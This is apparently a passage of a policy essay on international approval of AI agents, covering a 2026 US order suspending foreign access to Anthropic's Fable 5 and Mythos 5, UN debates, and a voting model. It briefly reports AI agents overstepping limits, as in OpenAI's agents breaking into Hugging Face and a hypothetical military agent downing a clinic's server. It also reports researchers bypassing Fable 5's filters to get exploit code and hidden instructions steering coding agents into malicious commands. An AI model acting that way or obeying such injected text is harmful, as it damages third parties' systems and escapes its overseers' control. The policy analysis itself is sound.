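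Governments would probably insist on an exit clause for AI too. Other members could end a departing state's permission to enter their networks on the day it gives notice, but still require it to keep and disclose logs of earlier operations for several years. The state would keep its agent but could not avoid an inquiry into the clinic's outage by leaving.

### Washington's control of Anthropic's models

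In June 2026 the United States used its authority over a domestic company to decide which AI models people in other countries could use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, and it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

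Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had filters for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected defenders. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 energy, water, health care and telecommunications organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to Mythos 5 and used it to look for flaws in their systems. The order was meant to prevent attacks on infrastructure, but it also took Mythos 5 away from people protecting that infrastructure.

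Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

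Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to a department letter quoted by Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. American organisations got it back first. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

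In this case, approval by one government had effects in many countries. It was also the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It soon affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

The episode shows that a national authority can act within hours, though nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had to meet. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

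If the grid controller had relied on Fable 5 through the cloud, the company would have lost access to the model that afternoon, regardless of what the four grid states had decided. The states should therefore require any approved controller to transfer control safely to the old relays when its model becomes unavailable.

### What the Europeans asked for

The European Commission first responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said Europe was "not a security risk" and that the cut-off showed why Europe should depend less on foreign technology (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

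A few days later, leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, France, discussed a more specific remedy, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to the strongest American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron argued this was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could disappear at any moment. German chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted close coordination with Washington but said that Europe also had to catch up (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). The summit ended without an agreement on access, and Clubic reports that Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

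A trusted partner would have access to the models but no say in whether that access is cut off. The European leaders were asking for a better position under American control, which is less than an approval regime would give them.

European researchers disagreed about the alternatives. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint European effort on the scale of Airbus, covering models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build a competitor to Mythos and preferred to secure access through contracts, data-centre investments and credible trade threats. A contract looks quicker, but an export order can override a company's promise, so Europe would also need a commitment from the American government.

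### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to the public should shape them. Before the meeting, an OpenAI executive said Altman would ask leaders to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and for companies' safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*.

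*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, agree on how to test models, get better at evaluating and verifying them, and report serious safety incidents internationally. These steps would give an approval body much of the evidence it needs, but not the power to refuse a deployment.

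Britain proposed rigorous testing, more openness towards governments and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. It also promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. A country with no laboratory of its own could use that help to examine an application, even if the G20 reaches no agreement.

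The United States refused to accept a global AI regulator. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI through new global structures, and urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. The meeting produced no international agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

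Washington's position is less contradictory than it may look after June. The American government can argue that it was controlling exports from its own territory, as states have long done. But other governments could use the same argument to control what enters their territory, which is all the clinic's country needs. Kratsios objected to new global structures, which some forms of approval would not require.

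### Four ways round the obstacle

Two rivals could accept the same limits without creating any outside body. They might promise that neither would let an AI agent enter the other's power grid. In September 2015 the United States and China made a similar promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Researchers at the security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese break-ins the following year, though the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

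Reciprocal limits let both governments keep their secrets and their freedom to act elsewhere, but they provide no independent examination and no protection for third countries. The military agent could comply with a pact between its government and the intruder's and still shut down the clinic's server.

Under mutual recognition, each state would set up its own approval authority, and the others would accept its decisions if it applied a common minimum standard. Aircraft certification already works partly this way. For the cyber case, Japan's independent commission is a possible starting point, though it would have to consider harm to foreigners as well as Japanese law. Each host state would list the authorities whose approvals it accepted and could remove one after a bad decision.

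Mutual recognition of national approvals is probably the most promising compromise for states that reject a world regulator. A ministry could have its agent approved without inspection by foreign officials or a vote by rival states. But the host state would give up its own examination and rely on an authority that belongs to the applicant's government. The authorities should at least share their test results and let partners rerun a sample of the tests.

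A company might also look for the most lenient authority. Suppose ten authorities each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, and they decide independently. If the company can apply to all ten, its chance of at least one approval is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The states could prevent this by making each company apply only in its home country and by sharing every refusal.

About thirty governments already recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have largely limited this recognition to relatively basic evaluations, while a smaller European group has accepted stricter ones from its own members. AI approvals might divide the same way, with many countries recognising approvals of low-risk systems and far fewer recognising approvals of agents that can break into computers.

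A regional regime covers fewer states but lets them cooperate more closely. It suits the grid, because the members would be the four states that could suffer a blackout. It is less suited to stopping intruders, who can rent servers on another continent. Trust between states in a region also doesn't automatically extend to their security services. EU member states share a trade policy, and most share a currency, but the EU's founding treaty still leaves national security to each state alone.

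States could instead opt in shared infrastructure one piece at a time, as the nuclear-weapon states do when they choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The four grid states could list their cross-border links and require joint approval for any AI controller connected to them. Payment systems and undersea cables could follow. Because no government would have to discuss its military agents, this version is the easiest to start, but for the same reason it does the least for the clinic. Governments might also list only the equipment they don't mind sharing control of. A country that hosts many servers could still protect itself this way by publishing which of its networks approved foreign agents may enter, and on what terms, and treating any other entry as a violation.

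## When states disagree about the threat

A country that lets approved foreign agents into its networks judges that the intruders those agents pursue are more dangerous than the agents themselves. Another government could accept all the evaluators' results and still refuse, because the tests measure only the agents and not the danger from intruders.

### Same test results, different votes

Suppose a state approves a system when

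q × D > p × L

Here q is the chance, in a given year, of an attack that the system would stop, and D is the damage avoided. The chance of a harmful malfunction in the same year is p, and L is the loss it would cause. The highest p the state will accept is therefore qD/L.

These figures are illustrative. Let D be $50 million and L be $500 million. A state that puts q at 0.2 expects the system to prevent $10 million in damage, so it accepts any p below 0.02. A state that puts q at 0.02 expects the system to prevent only $1 million, so it accepts only a p below 0.002. If evaluators find that p is 0.005, the first state votes for the system and the second votes against it, even though both accept the test results. The table adds a neighbour that gains nothing from the system and would lose $100 million if it malfunctioned.

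| State | Expected benefit | Expected cost at p = 0.005 | Highest p it accepts | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects attacks (q = 0.2) | 10 | 2.5 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Doubts them (q = 0.02) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.002 | No |
| Neighbour that gains nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |

The applicant could persuade the doubting state with a safer system. If the military agent carries out ten operations a year, a yearly risk of 0.002 means about one failure in 5,000 operations. By the rule of three, showing this would take 15,000 runs without a failure, which thirty cyber ranges could complete in about four days. This method works for random faults, but when an intruder is looking for the agent's weak points, nobody can measure p as precisely, and the two states may disagree about p as well.

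Better evidence about attacks could also change the vote. At p = 0.005, the system is worth approving once q exceeds 0.05, so both states could vote yes while still disagreeing about the threat. The doubting state wouldn't have to raise its estimate to 0.2. By Bayes' rule, a warning sign about 2.6 times as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't would be enough to change its vote.

No realistic test result would satisfy the neighbour. The state that expects attacks thinks it will gain 7.5 million, so it could pay the neighbour 1 million for its consent and both would gain. But if the neighbour distrusts the tests and puts p at 0.1, it will want at least 10 million, more than the first state expects to gain. A promise to pay the full 100 million after any malfunction avoids this dispute. It costs the first state 0.5 million a year on its own estimate, and it covers the neighbour whatever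 the neighbour believes about p. The promise is worth less if people could die, or if the neighbour doubts it could prove whose agent did the damage.

The clinic's country is in the same position as this neighbour. The three neighbours in the grid case are better off, because a controller that stops a frequency collapse protects them too. In the cyber case, one of the governments voting may be the one that sent the intruder. That government loses whatever the ministry gains, so no evidence about safety will persuade it to vote for approval.

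### What governments have said

The United States talks most about keeping its lead in AI. In February 2026 it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its delegate said such technologies would determine economic and strategic competition this century, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country was well ahead of China and intended to stay there, CNews's *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) reports. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed watching, according to VOA.

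American officials attribute much of that danger to Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the government to test them for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. That September, NIST reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Other laboratories can check that claim, and a model's nationality may now be a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked. In Gray Swan's tests of December 2026, the model that attackers hijacked most easily came from Nvidia, an American company.

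China's envoys call for human control and object to restrictions on technology. Fu Cong, its UN ambassador, said in September 2026 that people must always keep the final decision over military AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). In the same speech he attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. In July, Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, had defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides* (2026). These principles also suit China's commercial position, because it sells AI models abroad and cannot freely buy the best American chips.

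Russia pressed for a binding treaty on cyber security in July 2026 at the UN's Global Mechanism, the permanent forum on cyber norms, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that takes part in the talks. On AI, however, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide its own measures for human control, and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus among governments, Xinhua reported.

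In November a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The text excludes military uses. According to CNews, a Russian diplomat said Western governments had objected mainly to sharing technology and helping other countries develop. The resolution also warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI. The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December.

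The European Union's main complaint is that governments are making decisions without enough evidence. Roberto Viola of the European Commission told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that they were basing decisions "on projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). He pointed out that AI can both help run a power grid and probe it for weaknesses. The EU already has common rules for high-risk systems and wants independent research to guide international rules.

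Many poorer countries mainly fear exclusion. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for them in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that they could become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data. The fear has a basis, since in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent.

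*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group that put building up countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few AI experts might therefore care more about getting a seat and some training than about the failure rate of any one agent.

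### Facts, values and bargaining

The founders of an approval regime would need to know which disagreements more evidence could settle. Governments can disagree about facts, such as q and p. They can also agree on both but value the outcomes differently, for example if one minds a foreign agent's intrusion far more than the other does. Or a government may take a position to trade it for something else.

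| Claim | Mostly about | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are easier to hijack | Fact | Tests that both countries run on the same models |
| An agent will break its instructions under pressure | Fact | More realistic tests and a record of incidents |
| People must take the final military decisions | Values | Agreement on which decisions count |
| Development matters more than safety | Values | Money for both, so that fewer states have to choose |
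| Safety rules protect a Western monopoly | Facts about motives, and bargaining | Guaranteed access for states that follow the rules |

A government that doesn't apply its principle to itself may be bargaining. Russia asks for binding rules in cyberspace but resisted them for autonomous weapons. The United States says each country should govern AI for itself, yet it used an export order in June 2026 to decide which models other countries could use. A government may have good reasons to treat two subjects differently, so inconsistency doesn't prove bad faith, but the government should have to give those reasons.

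Governments can also keep evidence out of the discussions. Before the Global Mechanism's July session, they blocked 50 non-governmental groups from taking part in the formal meetings. Russia alone raised 43 objections, according to Canada's delegate in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia replied that the groups it had blocked made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks, and complained that others had kept out Russian groups. The EU noted that its own security research institute was among the excluded groups, some of which might have helped to estimate q.

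### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give governments a common set of facts. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The members, who include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Ukraine abstained from the vote because it thought the Russian expert's ties to state institutions, including a large state-owned bank, created a conflict of interest.

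The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) presents the panel's first findings. Its members agreed that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them are accumulating. They also cited a study in which attackers hid instructions in material that widely used coding agents read, tricking the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. They warned that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the strongest models.

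These findings are relevant to p, and they should make it harder to accept a ministry's assurances about its agent without outside tests. They carry some weight because experts from rival countries reached them together, although no member had to endorse every point. The panel can also work fairly quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that by September the panel had published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months earlier.

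The panel can do much less about q. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot assess how likely a foreign military's agents are to attack a defence ministry. It has no power to inspect laboratories. It also doesn't recommend policies, and Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. Avoiding recommendations probably helps the experts keep working together, but it means the panel will not tell a government whether a p of 0.005 is low enough.

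The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. States will disagree about how long to wait, and each can cite the panel to support its own timetable. In the model, a year's delay for better tests costs the state that expects attacks 7.5 million in lost protection, while the doubting state believes the delay saves it 1.5 million.

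For the civilian grid, the four states could ask the panel's members or similar experts to judge the controller's evidence. The cyber case would need a separate group that can see secret intelligence. That group could publish ranges for p and q, and leave each government to explain any vote the ranges didn't support.

### Parallel glossaries

Some disputes may arise because states use terms differently, a problem the parallel glossaries of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue are meant to clear up. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary, which has no official standing, in August 2024 and has added ten terms since, most recently in January 2026.

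The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or that immediately makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Because the second kind of damage need not be permanent, a nationwide blackout could be catastrophic even if power returned the next day, so the grid controller might qualify. The military agent's mistake at the clinic clearly would not. If another state reserved the word for events that kill millions, the two states could both promise to prevent catastrophes and still disagree about whether the promise covered the controller.

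Another entry fits the cyber case better. It describes a military AI crisis in which governments have little confidence they can tell which of their own actions will escalate it, or whether the other side's actions are intentional. The definition covers deliberate, accidental and unauthorised use, so two governments could treat an event as this kind of crisis before they knew who was to blame.

A glossary can show states where they disagree without resolving the disagreement. The American entry on meaningful human control adopts the Center for a New American Security's standard, which does not require that a person be able to intervene. A Chinese official could understand that entry fully and still want a person to approve each target. The founders should therefore write their own definitions into the rules and test them on examples. The first test should be whether an officer's general order,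 given weeks earlier, counts as control over the choice of four servers.

### Joint exercises

An exercise would test those definitions under pressure. From 7 to 11 December 2026, the Global Mechanism's expert groups are due to discuss invented scenarios. Russia has also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to train developing countries. Exercises would give states that fear exclusion some practical experience, even if they achieved nothing else.

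The most useful version for an approval board would be a mock application. Each government would receive the same invented test report, write down its estimates of q and p, and vote. The organisers would then change one fact at a time. If a government switched from no to yes when p fell from 0.005 to 0.001, the dispute was about safety. If it voted no at any p, it probably objected to the applicant or had nothing to gain. In the grid case, the four operators could rehearse a winter power failure on a simulator and compare what each had expected the controller to do.

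Governments would hide their real plans, and officials who know rivals are watching may perform for them. The exercise would still reveal misunderstandings about definitions and deadlines, which nobody has much reason to fake.

### Rules for dangers that everyone recognises

States could also start with measures that depend least on their estimates of the threat. Anthropic's Dario Amodei presented his proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons work as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

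The threshold model may explain why these are promising. If no government admits to wanting a capability, D is close to zero for all of them, so they can refuse it however much they disagree about q. A reporting rule is easy because it lets states share news of a malfunction without deciding whether the system was worth having. Experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard in July also suggested that Washington and Beijing cooperate on incidents involving downloadable models and on reporting risks to the financial system.

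But this approach leaves out the systems that governments most want. The military agent is valuable to its ministry because it can enter foreign servers, and the countries that own those servers dislike it for the same reason. The danger from the grid controller is closer to a shared one, because all four states would suffer if the grid collapsed. Their engineers can also estimate the likelihood of a collapse from the same records of power station failures.

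### Do governments mean what they say?

A sceptic would say this takes official statements too seriously. States have reason to exaggerate the threat of attack when they want their own agent approved, and the danger of malfunction when they are voting on a rival's. Governments would then quote scientific reports to support positions they had already chosen. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that Russia accuses Western states of trying to use the Security Council to entrench their superiority in AI, and American officials could say much the same about Russia's proposals.

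History partly supports the sceptic. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. He may have believed it, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew it was false and had encouraged the belief by boasting about how fast his factories made missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States.

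The best reply is that rivals have made agreements without settling such arguments. Accascina points out that Washington and Moscow helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1953 and 1957, when any arrangement had looked politically impossible. In 1963 they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept only two or three.

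When the United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, they could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the United States put its own definition in a separate statement. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile larger than that definition allowed, without breaking the agreement. The limits on the number of launchers still held, because each side could count the other's launchers from space. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that countries may not trust each other, so any agreements have to be verifiable (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

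These precedents support fixed limits more than they support an approval board. The superpowers had to accept a limit on launchers only once, whereas board members would have to weigh the threat again with every application. Founders who expect lasting disagreement should therefore settle as much as possible in the rules, including the highest failure rate allowed for each class of missions, before anyone knows who will apply.

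States could also discourage exaggeration by requiring each state to declare the highest malfunction risk it would accept from its own agents. The board would hold each state to the same limit when that state voted on other states' agents. A ministry that exaggerated the threat to get a risky agent approved would then have to accept equally risky foreign agents on its own country's servers.
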